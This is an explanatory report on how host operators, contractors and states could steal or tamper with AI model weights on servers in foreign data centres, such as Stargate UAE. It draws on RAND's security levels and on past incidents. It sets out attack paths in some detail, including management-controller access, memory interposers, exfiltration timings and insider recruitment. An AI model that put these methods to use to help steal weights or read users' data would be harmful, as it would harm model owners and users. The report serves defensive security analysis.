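# Physical and administrative access to AI servers in foreign data centres: the threat from host operators and states

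## AI servers abroad and the people who can reach them

An AI company that serves customers in another country may run its model on servers in a data centre there. A local company may own the building, employ the staff or own the servers. The model is stored as a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The AI company must therefore keep the file secret from the people who run the data centre and from the government whose police can enter it.

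The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine what it does with any input. Training is expensive because it takes large numbers of specialised chips weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, only reads the weights, and its cost is trivial next to that of training. Anyone who takes a copy of the weights can run the model without restrictions, strip out its safety measures and retrain it for harmful purposes, as elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The company that made the model cannot recall the copy or switch it off. The file is also small enough to carry. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and pocket-sized drives can hold more.

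A model's weights have to be stored where the model runs, because the chip works through them again for each word or part of a word it generates. If the weights of a trillion-weight model stayed in California and a chip in Abu Dhabi fetched them over a link of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second, transferring the one-terabyte file would take 80 seconds for each word. Many models use only a fraction of their weights for each word, but the wait would still be too long for practical use. By comparison, an AI chip reads its own memory at several terabytes a second.

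Some customers will not accept an AI company doing all the processing at home and sending only the answers abroad. OpenAI now sells "inference residency", a guarantee that chips inside a chosen region do the processing. Its help page, *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, lists three regions: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* attributes the demand to banks, hospitals and government bodies that need assurance that the processing never leaves the country. To give a customer in Europe or the UAE this guarantee, an American company has to place a copy of its model's weights abroad.

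### Inside the machine

A server is a computer without a screen or keyboard, built to slide into a rack. Its processor (CPU) runs the operating system and assigns work. Its main memory is on memory modules, small circuit boards that in most servers plug into slots and can be removed by hand. AI chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), do the heavy arithmetic, and each has its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the same sealed package. When a model starts up, its weights typically move from a disk or the network into main memory, then across a connector on the circuit board into the HBM, where they stay while the model runs.

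Two further parts let people control the server without going near it. The hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines that behave like separate computers, so that a data centre can rent one server to several customers. It runs beneath the virtual machines and allots their memory, which it can read on an ordinary server. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server's main circuit board. It has its own network connection and keeps working when the server is off. A technician on another continent can use it to turn the server on and off, watch its screen output, replace its built-in software or start it from a disk image they choose.

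Administrative access is control of a server through its software and management tools. Physical access is the ability to touch the machine, which includes opening it, altering it and removing parts. Many people in a data centre have only one of the two.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers classify data by what is happening to it. Weights are data at rest when they are stored on a disk, data in transit when they are crossing a network, and data in use when they are in memory and the chip is calculating with them.

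Ordinary encryption protects model weights well on disks and networks. The company scrambles the file with a secret key, so a thief who steals the disk or taps the cable cannot read it. But a chip cannot run the model on encrypted weights, except with cryptographic methods that remain far too slow for large models. The server therefore has to decrypt the weights, and from then on both the weights and the key are readable in its memory. According to an explainer by elsiejang1, the operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider's administrative tools can all reach this memory. The explainer adds that attackers turned to data in memory once encryption of disks and networks became standard.

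Hardware makers offer a defence called confidential computing, which uses features of the processor, and more recently of the AI chip, to keep data unreadable to the machine's administrator even during processing. It works with attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying itself and the software it runs, using a key built into the chip during manufacture. A remote party can check that statement before sending anything secret.

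### Building abroad: Stargate UAE

The industry measures data centre capacity by the electrical power a site can draw. The Middle East has roughly 1 gigawatt, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported by the business publication EnterpriseAM. Cheap energy and available land attract foreign companies.

The best-known project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's May 2025 announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, describes a 1-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI called it the first of ten partnerships with countries that it hoped to form in an initial phase. The partners are G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company; the American firms Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco; and SoftBank of Japan. According to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies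 its GB300 systems and Cisco supplies the networking. The cluster is planned as part of a 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could draw as much power as a quarter of current demand.

Stargate UAE's first phase has slipped a little. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi sovereign investor Mubadala, said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), which also reported more than 5,000 workers on the site. In October 2026 El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* described that phase as almost finished. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks data centres from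 satellite images and company disclosures, still listed the site as under construction with zero megawatts in operation when it was updated on 18 November. But Epoch AI's newest image of the site is a year old, so the zero may reflect a lack of recent evidence. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 200 megawatts in December 2026, with the computing power of about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the full gigawatt in January 2028, with the power of about two million.

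Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites six people familiar with the matter who said the UAE is rethinking the design of the rest of the campus after Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf. Four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. G42 said work was progressing as planned. If the dispersal goes ahead, the same number of chips will need more gates, guards and cabling between sites. American policy is also unsettled. In November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*.

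OpenAI's models already run in the UAE. An OpenAI help page lists the GPT-5.6 family as available there with in-country processing. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi government has a pilot in which OpenAI's models help officials check food import applications against its rules, using GPUs in data centres inside the UAE. A model's weights have to be where the processing takes place, so we can infer that the weights of a recent OpenAI model are now on servers in the country. The help page does not specify which building houses the servers or who operates it.

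### Who holds the building, the machine and the keys

The company that developed the model and wants to keep its weights secret, the model owner, can place servers abroad in three ways.

An organisation that keeps AI servers abroad can have its own building there, or a cloud company from its home country can run one for it. elsiejang1 thinks American export policy is moving towards data centres in partner countries run by American cloud firms. Even then, many of the guards and technicians are likely to be local, and the host state still has legal and physical power over the site.

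Perhaps more often, the model owner leases from a local company, the host operator. In colocation, several companies keep their own servers in the same building, each in a locked cage or rack, and the operator provides floor space, electricity, cooling and security. If the model owner rents the servers too, the operator normally runs the hypervisor and the BMCs.

In another arrangement, the customer, such as a ministry or a bank, owns all the infrastructure, and the model owner sends it encrypted weights. Some governments and companies want AI on their own premises to keep control of their data. The National gives the example of Aleria, an Abu Dhabi firm that helps them do this. The model owner keeps only the key, which its key server sends to the customer's machine once that machine has passed an attestation check. Without confidential computing, this would amount to handing over the model,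 because the customer's administrator could read the weights from memory as soon as the machine decrypted them.

| Arrangement | Building | Hardware | Management software | Keys to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own building abroad | Model owner or its cloud partner | Model owner or its cloud partner | Model owner or its cloud partner | Model owner |
| Colocation | Host operator | Model owner | Model owner | Model owner |
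| Leased servers | Host operator | Host operator | Usually the host operator | Model owner, with a working copy on the server |
| Customer's machines | Customer | Customer | Customer | Model owner, until the machine passes its check |

The protection described in the last column is weaker than it appears. A model owner can store the master key in its home country, but any server that runs the model needs the means to decrypt it. On ordinary hardware, those means are held in memory, where anyone who controls the management software can get at them.

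Stargate UAE does not fit neatly into any of these rows. G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster for OpenAI, and its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres is the developer. Epoch AI thinks G42 is likely to own the chips too. If so, local companies would hold the building and the hardware, while the American operators, OpenAI and Oracle, would control at least part of the management software. OpenAI's announcement lists the partners and the capacity in megawatts but does not specify who will control access to the servers.

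### One server through a working week

In this example, a model owner rents a server from a local operator, in a data hall that other companies also use. The week described below is invented, but the jobs in it are ordinary.

An operator's system administrator needs full rights over a machine to update its hypervisor. Without confidential computing, those rights also let the administrator copy the memory of every virtual machine on it, including model weights. The administrator can log in from outside the building, or even from another country.

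When a server freezes, a technician can restart it remotely through its baseboard management controller (BMC). That technician may work for the operator, the server's manufacturer or a contractor in a third country, and the model owner may never learn their name. Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) quotes Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, as saying in November 2026 that data centre protection has to reach "every vendor with remote access to its systems".

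When a server's memory module develops errors, a repair contractor may enter the data centre, open the server, replace the module and take the faulty one away. Encryption at rest would protect the contents of a disk removed this way, but the contractor could also add hardware during the few minutes the server is open. For example, they could install an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and observes or alters the data passing between them.

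Guards control the doors of a data centre at all hours, but they admit electricians, cooling engineers, cleaners and fire inspectors. They also admit engineers from other tenants, whose servers may be only a few metres away, behind a wire cage. If the operator splits a server between customers, a stranger's virtual machine runs on the same processor and hypervisor as the model owner's. A model owner can avoid this by renting whole machines.

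Police can bring an order that, depending on local law, may oblige the operator to hand over a disk or the whole server, and may forbid the operator to tell the customer. An intelligence service can instead recruit or compel someone with access to the site, and most of those people live under the host state's law. elsiejang1 raises this as a particular worry about data centres abroad, because the state could force local employees or operators to cooperate with its intelligence services. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM more generally that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it.

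States can agree to give up some of this power. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter it without Estonian approval. This agreement is between two governments and covers public records. EnterpriseAM reports that no Gulf state has one like it yet.

In Abu Dhabi, the operator and the state are not clearly separate. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters. His ownership is not evidence that he intends to misuse access to the servers, but at this site the same person could issue both an owner's instructions and a request from the state's security apparatus.

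## What threat analyses say about host operators and host states

Work on weight theft usually starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It sorts attackers into five classes and sets a Security Level (SL) for each, and later writers use its terms. Several of its measures are directly relevant to foreign hosts, though such hosts are not its main subject.

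### Five attackers and five levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies. Six came from national security agencies and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage.

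From this material it compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights. It included a vector if the team found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The evidence for a few of the advanced state methods is therefore testimony that outsiders cannot check.

The experts then helped score how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. It takes into account whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so a difference of one point means little. RAND reports that opinions varied most on physical and human methods and on the most capable attackers,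 which matter most for servers abroad.

Each Security Level is the protection needed to stop one class of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, or one insider with good access | Up to $1 million |
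| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

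### Physical access, insiders and confidential computing

RAND says that someone with physical access to a machine can usually get the information on it, even when the data is encrypted. An intruder can leave behind a small device or a program that captures the password or key when a legitimate user next logs in.

RAND's scores suggest that people are an easier target than tamper-resistant hardware. Bribery and extortion each score 4 for crime groups and standard state operations, and 5 for top-priority state operations. Breaking open the hardware scores 1, 2 and 3 for the same three classes. Recruiters can also lie about who they are, so an employee who would refuse a foreign spy may help someone who claims to be campaigning for more openness about AI.

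Some of the SL3 and SL4 measures concern the building's owner. At SL3, the AI company or a high-end security firm should supply the guards, rather than the owner. Every path from a public space to the machines should pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and no other organisation should share the machines that store weights. At SL4, the company's hardware needs at least a room of its own, and no third party may ever have access to the weights. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet the SL4 rules for storing weights. A rented rack in a shared hall guarded by the operator's own staff therefore falls short of SL3, even without considering any threat from the host state.

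RAND includes confidential computing at SL4. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but RAND set conditions. The trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area of the processor, must resist physical attack. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. It must run only audited code, and that code may output only the model's answers. In 2024 the GPU versions of the technology did not meet the first condition, and chip makers still generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

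### Revisions since 2024

Two years ago RAND wrote that SL5, the top security level, was not possible at the time and would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) revises that view for one kind of site. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models and concludes that existing technology is enough to build them, though they would have limited connections and fixed software. A separate group has begun to turn SL5 into a detailed standard and has published a first revision, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

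*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing levels for weights, renames them "weight security levels", and adds a parallel set for the techniques and know-how behind a model. It lists 44 attack vectors against that know-how, and the people consulted for it rated human methods as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Unlike a terabyte of weights, a technique can leak in a conversation. An operator's staff may also learn some of the know-how by watching how a company sets up its servers.

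Lee's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report for the think tank New America, divides data centre security into six layers, including physical access and geopolitics. Lee warns that building where energy and land are cheap, as in Southeast Asia, can raise the risk. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards, lists capable states and sophisticated insiders among the attackers an AI data centre has to expect.

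### Who can reach the machine, and what they might want

The table below sorts the people around a leased server abroad by their position, because they do not fit neatly into five classes ordered by budget. A technician with tools but no budget may be closer to the weights than a well-funded team on another continent. The entries are inferences from the jobs these people do, and local conditions could change any of them.

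| Attacker | Access | Time available | Fear of detection | Likely aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's administrator | Hypervisor and remote management tools | Months or years of ordinary shifts | High: dismissal and prosecution | Copying weights, reading users' data |
| Technician or repair contractor | The opened machine | Minutes or hours per visit, often with repeat visits | High: cameras and visitor logs | Adding a device, taking a drive |
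| Other tenant | Nearby racks, or the same processor if the operator splits servers | The length of the lease | Fairly high, but lower if its home state protects it | Copying weights, reading users' data |
| Operator's management | Everything the staff can reach, plus guards, cameras and logs | The length of the contract | Moderate: lost customers and chip supplies | Copying weights, reading users' data |
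| Host state | Any machine on its territory, by order or by force | No fixed limit | Low at home, higher abroad | All four |
| Third state working through any of them | Whatever its recruit can reach | As long as the recruit stays in place | High for the recruit, lower for the state | Copying weights, disabling machines in a conflict |

The four aims of a hostile host operator or state are copying the weights, altering the model, reading users' data, and seizing or disabling the machines. RAND's study covers only the first.

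Someone who can write to the server's storage could replace the model's weights with a retrained version that, for example, gives slanted answers about the host government or writes code with hidden flaws. Checking the file's digital signature would catch a crude swap, unless the attacker also controls the software that does the checking.

Users' questions and the model's answers pass through the same memory as the weights. They are far smaller than the weights, often a few kilobytes each, so limits on outgoing traffic do little to protect them. A host state may also want them more than it wants the model if the users are its own ministries, banks or dissidents.

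Seizing or disabling the machines takes no technical skill, and encryption does not prevent it. A state that does this gains computing hardware or denies a service to others, but it learns nothing about the model weights unless it also gets the decryption key.

### How a host state differs from a burglar

Unlike a burglar, who has to finish before the police arrive, a host state commands the police and can hold a server for years. It can send the chips to a laboratory to get past their hardware protections. RAND lists drilling, acid, freezing and lasers among the known methods. If the first attempt destroys a chip, the state can try again on another from the same data centre.

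Main memory and high-bandwidth memory lose their contents soon after the power goes off, so a state that wants the model weights might prefer to attach its equipment to the running server in the data centre rather than seize it. The operator can tell the model owner that the rack needed electrical repairs. Data centres do have electrical faults, and a model owner thousands of kilometres away may be unable to tell a real one from an invented one.

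A foreign spy who approaches a technician risks being refused and reported to the authorities. If the host state orders the operator's staff to help and keep silent, the authorities they would report to are the ones making the request.

The model owner's evidence of who went near a machine is also at risk, because at a leased site the operator controls the guards, door records and camera footage that normally provide it. At SL4, RAND recommends that staff know where to report suspected access, including to an outside body such as the FBI. But a technician who reports to the equivalent agency in the host country may be reporting to the state responsible for the access.

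For these reasons the feasibility scores are a poor guide to what a host state could do. RAND gives military takeover of a facility the lowest score for every class of attacker except the top one, which gets a 2. The scores take account of an attacker's willingness, and RAND expects a takeover to be enormously costly and to provoke retaliation. But a host state would not have to invade another country. One of RAND's two examples is Myanmar's army, which sent soldiers into data centres across its own country on the day of the 2021 coup.

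RAND acknowledges that most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign country is trying to steal the weights secretly. It adds that organisations in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home will have a "significantly harder time" than its discussion implies. A site abroad could therefore have every SL4 measure and still be vulnerable to the host state.

### How long it takes to copy a model

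The size of a model's weights gives them some protection against theft. The think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which calls weights uniquely defensible because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and because moving that much data is hard to hide. The paper lists three ways to send weights out of a data centre: the main network, the separate network for managing the servers, and covert channels.

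The one-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes. A cautious thief might send only one megabyte a second to hide the theft among the server's normal traffic, which would take about 12 days.

A thief may not need a model's whole weight file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is cut to four bits, which halves the file's size, and that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises defenders to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

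| What the thief copies | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full file, 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 11.6 days |
| Four-bit version, 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 5.8 days |
| A tenth of the full size, 100 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 28 hours |

A model owner who watches the network has a fair chance of noticing the fast transfer while it is running or soon afterwards. The slow transfer takes days, which gives the owner longer to notice it, but each day's traffic looks less suspicious. Defenders can slow the theft further by capping outgoing traffic.

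None of this applies to someone who carries the data out by hand. Pulling a drive from a server takes a minute or two and creates no network traffic to cap or monitor. If a technician walks a one-terabyte drive from the rack to the gate in five minutes, the data moves at an average of about 27 gigabits a second, faster than the network link in the example.

The drive will normally hold encrypted weights, so the thief still needs the key. A thief who takes the whole server has both the encrypted file and the chips that the model owner trusted to decrypt it, and can work on them for as long as he keeps them. The size of the file is a real obstacle for a remote hacker, but when the host has access to the building, the secrecy of the weights depends almost entirely on whether the hardware can protect the key.

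### Renting the rack next door

*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) argues that a Chinese company does not need to hack an American AI developer if it can rent space beside it. Sara Shah is a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Tal Feldman has worked as an AI engineer for several federal agencies.

Shah and Feldman begin with the colocation market, which accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of computing capacity. American companies are looking for space in the same Southeast Asian markets where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are building. Vacancies are near zero, and landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are, so an American company's servers may stand inches from those of a company bound by Chinese intelligence law. They add that short-term local contractors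 routinely swap servers, so a tenant or technician with regular access could get past the card readers and cameras and plant a listening device or fit an altered part.

The market evidence is the strongest, but the 90 per cent figure overstates the exposure because it is based on the number of buildings. Colocation accounts for only about a fifth of capacity, and the largest AI clusters tend to have whole buildings to themselves. A model served to customers from a few rented racks is therefore more likely to share a building with a Chinese tenant than a model being trained on a hundred thousand chips.

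Shah and Feldman also point to flaws in virtualisation software and GPUs that let one tenant see another's data. RAND cites one called LeftoverLocals, revealed in January 2024, which let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's memory. But the attacker has to be running programs on the same machine, so renting the next rack is not enough.

There is some laboratory evidence for the listening device. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room by picking up electrical signals with equipment that cost $3,000. Many experts think such signals carry too little data to leak a whole model, so an attacker could more realistically steal a key. Even that would probably be harder in a hall full of other machines, but RAND's SL4 measures still keep untrusted devices out of the room.

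The claim that a tenant could get into another company's cage and change its hardware is plausible, but Shah and Feldman name no case in which one tenant stole from another this way. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which American officials shut down in 2024. The officials feared surveillance of the base, so the example is little evidence of what tenants do to each other.

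I would put more weight on the contractors than on the neighbours.

A repair worker already has permission to open the server, and any state can recruit one, whether or not a Chinese company rents space in the building. Shah and Feldman say the minimum is to know who the other tenants are. That is inexpensive and worth doing, but it doesn't stop a state from recruiting a repair worker.

### Reasons for a host not to steal

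A host that depends on American chips and trade has strong reasons not to copy the model weights. A Gulf or Southeast Asian operator needs new chips every few years, and most of the best ones come from American companies that need their government's permission to export them. If the operator or its government were caught copying a model, it could lose access to those chips, its foreign customers and perhaps its wider trade with the United States. The stolen model would also lose much of its value as newer ones appeared. A host whose ministries and companies already use the model locally needs a copy less.

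On this argument, theft pays if the copy is worth more to the host than the loss from being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. For example, using invented figures, if a copy is worth $1 billion to the host and losing its chip supplies would cost it $20 billion, theft pays only when the chance of being caught is below 5 per cent.

The threat of punishment may not deter a host from copying data, because copying is hard to detect. It removes nothing, and the host controls most of the records that would show it. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This suggests that a host could reasonably hope to escape punishment, although some victims may have found out and retaliated quietly.

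Dependence on trade also deters some attackers more than others. It should restrain a government or a company's management, which would bear the loss, and discourage open seizure. It does little to restrain an underpaid technician bribed by a third state. It may also fail in a war, after a change of government, or once the United States has cut off chip supplies for some other reason, because the host then has less to lose.

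### What the laboratories claim

Leading AI companies publish policies that tie the security of a model to how dangerous it is. RAND cites the 2023 versions of two of them, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such policies often define their levels by the attackers a model should be protected from, but RAND found in 2024 that the policies did not yet set out concrete plans for security measures.

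The companies do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have had to estimate them. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, put most of them between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American laboratories to have the option of SL5. She stressed that this was her own estimate, and it is now more than a year old. If it was right, most leading laboratories in May 2025 could not have counted on stopping a standard operation by a capable state, even at home.

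A promise to protect weights from "insiders" may not cover a foreign host. RAND defines insiders as people within the organisation, such as a senior member of its research team. The administrator of a leased server works for another company and fits better under a different entry on RAND's list, vendors with access to information. A policy that covers servers abroad would have to specify whether the operator's staff count as insiders, and whether the states it is meant to stop include the host state.

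## Recorded cases of operators, staff and states reaching servers

The five cases below concern ordinary servers and network equipment, which handled private browsing, chat messages, telephone traffic, defence data and business files. None involves AI model weights, but the cases are relevant because AI servers have the same kinds of management tools and network cables as other servers, travel by the same freight companies, and stand in buildings that are as easy to attack from the air.

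### A management account in Finland

NordVPN sells virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a customer's internet traffic from others by sending it through the company's servers. In early 2018 it rented one of those servers from a data centre in Finland. A NordVPN board member named the host as Creanova, according to a Bloomberg report cited in CyberScoop's *NordVPN admits ‘isolated’ data breach was discovered last year*.

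According to NordVPN (2019), the server went into service on 31 January 2018, and an intruder probably got in around 5 March. The intruder used an account on the server's remote-management system, which NordVPN says the data centre had added without telling the company. The data centre deleted the account on 20 March but did not tell NordVPN. NordVPN learned of the breach on 13 April 2019, almost 13 months after the deletion, and says it shredded the server that day. It told the public in October 2019, saying it had first needed to check more than 5,000 other servers.

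The intruder does not seem to have worked for the host or for a government. An anonymous poster on the message board 8chan claimed to have had root access (full administrative rights) and showed access to two other VPN companies' servers. NordVPN says the intruder took a TLS key, which a website uses to prove its identity to a visitor's browser. An attacker with a valid key and a position on the visitor's network could have impersonated the site. The key had expired by the time NordVPN disclosed the intrusion, and the company says it could never have decrypted VPN traffic.

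NordVPN and Creanova disagreed about who was to blame. Creanova's chief executive told The Register that all its servers came with a remote-access tool and that NordVPN had neglected its own security. Accounts of the dates also conflict, as CyberScoop reported that the server went offline on 5 March 2018, more than a year before NordVPN says it destroyed it.

On an AI server without confidential computing, an intruder with root access could have copied the weights from memory. The account stayed open for about 15 days after the break-in, long enough for even the slow, 12-day theft described earlier. The model owner would then not have known about the copy for more than a year.

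NordVPN now encrypts the hard disk of every new server. This protects the data if a disk is stolen but does little against an intruder who logs in as administrator while the server is running. NordVPN also said in 2020 that it was moving to colocated servers that it would own. Owning the servers gives it control over the management accounts, but it has to buy hardware in every country where it operates.

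The operator's silence is the most worrying part for a model owner. If NordVPN's account is right, the operator found an intrusion, removed the embarrassing evidence and kept its customer. An honest operator may also say nothing about a break-in by somebody else, to avoid losing customers.

### Intercepted messages at two hosting companies

In October 2023 the operator of jabber.ru and xmpp.ru, a public messaging service popular in Russia, reported that someone had been intercepting its users' encrypted traffic. The service rented servers from the German hosting company Hetzner and the American hosting company Linode. *On the jabber.ru MITM attack*, published by Snikket, which makes a chat program that uses the same protocol, says the interception lasted at least 90 days and possibly as long as six months.

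When a chat program connects to a server, the server presents a certificate, a file in which a recognised authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to that internet address. Many authorities issue certificates automatically to applicants who pass a test showing that they control the address, such as placing a file on the server there. Someone who controls the server's network connection can answer the test in the server's place and obtain a certificate, so the interceptor did not have to break the encryption or open the servers.

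According to *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, the attacker intercepted traffic at both hosts using a certificate that the service had never authorised. Users' programs accepted the certificate because a genuine authority had issued it. The attacker could then decrypt each message, read it, re-encrypt it and send it on.

The interceptor mistakenly let a certificate expire, and the service's operator investigated the resulting error. Snikket notes that the interception ended shortly after it was discovered.

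Nobody has established who carried out the interception. Snikket mentions law enforcement or a breach of both hosts' infrastructure as possibilities. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* says the German state was probably responsible, perhaps working with other states, but that both hosts may have complied voluntarily with a request. A state seems more likely than a criminal, because police could order two competing companies to cooperate at once, while a criminal would have had to break into each. But this evidence is circumstantial and would look much the same if a foreign intelligence agency had broken into both.

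This method poses little threat to a model owner who encrypts the weights with its own key before sending them abroad, since the interceptor would collect only ciphertext. Users are more exposed, because a host that diverts the server's traffic may be able to read their questions and the model's answers without touching the machine if ordinary certificates are the only protection.

The decryption key could be at risk in the same way. If the model owner's key server identifies the machine abroad only by its internet address and certificate, an interceptor could pose as that machine and receive the key. Attestation is meant to prevent this by requiring a signature made with a key inside the processor.

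### Equipment opened on its way to the customer

Someone can also alter a machine before its owner installs it. Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* (2014) reproduced part of a June 2010 internal newsletter from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden had leaked. The newsletter describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network devices on their way to its targets. Staff took the packages to a secret location, installed implants that would later contact the agency, repacked the devices and sent them on.

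In the newsletter's example, an implant in equipment for Syria's state telecommunications company began reporting back after several months. An accompanying photograph shows people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, an American manufacturer. Cisco's chief executive later complained to President Obama.

This is strong evidence that the method worked, because the agency that used it wrote the account for colleagues. It does not show how many shipments the agency opened or whether manufacturers could have noticed. An agency may also be more willing to tell its own staff about its successes than its failures.

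A state that hosts foreign-owned AI servers is well placed to do the same. Its customs officers can lawfully hold a crate at the airport for days, and the model owner would expect some delay. Every later shipment of spare parts carries the same risk. An implant in a server's baseboard management controller, for example, would give its maker administrative access from the first day of service, before the model owner had loaded any weights.

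### Engineers in China and their American escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems of the US Department of Defense. Because the engineers could not hold the required clearances, Microsoft relied on Americans it called digital escorts. An engineer described the work, and an escort entered the commands. Some escorts lacked the technical skill to recognise a harmful command.

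Microsoft defended the arrangement as consistent with government requirements, but within days it said engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud systems. ProPublica documented an opportunity for espionage but did not show that any engineer had used it.

The servers in this case were American and run by an American company, and the foreign access came through the company's support staff. A model owner who avoids local operators and rents from a cloud company of its own country may therefore still depend on engineers in a third country. The escorts also show that supervision promised in a contract may be inadequate if the supervisor lacks technical knowledge. For example, an employee sent to watch a local technician replace a memory module has to be able to recognise both the correct module and an interposer.

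### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near a data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS listed structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, as quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

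AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres, far enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. According to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the zones of a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other. A drone campaign could easily reach all of them. The same report says that guards, fences and cameras protect the sites from intruders but not from missiles.

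AWS's Bahrain region was disrupted a second time later in March. Nation Thailand could not confirm whether a drone had hit the site or only come down nearby (*AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, 2026). In April a second zone failed, and the whole region went offline.

On 15 September AWS acknowledged it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company had tried every option for recovering what customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time. AWS said the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers had already moved to other regions. AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

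In these drone strikes, a hostile third state, Iran, destroyed servers. A drone strike does not give the attacker access to stored data, and the reports do not suggest that Iran obtained any.

An AI company in the same position would lose chips and service but hardly any information, because it keeps the original weights at home and can send another copy. Its customers would have a harder time. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that organisations using clouds in the Middle East should move their computing elsewhere, but a ministry or bank cannot easily do that if it bought in-country processing because its data may not leave the country.

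### What happened to the damaged machines

AWS says it is replacing the affected infrastructure in the UAE and is in contact with the authorities in the UAE and Bahrain. Reports of its September updates do not cover where the damaged servers and drives are now, who guards them, or whether anyone has destroyed them.

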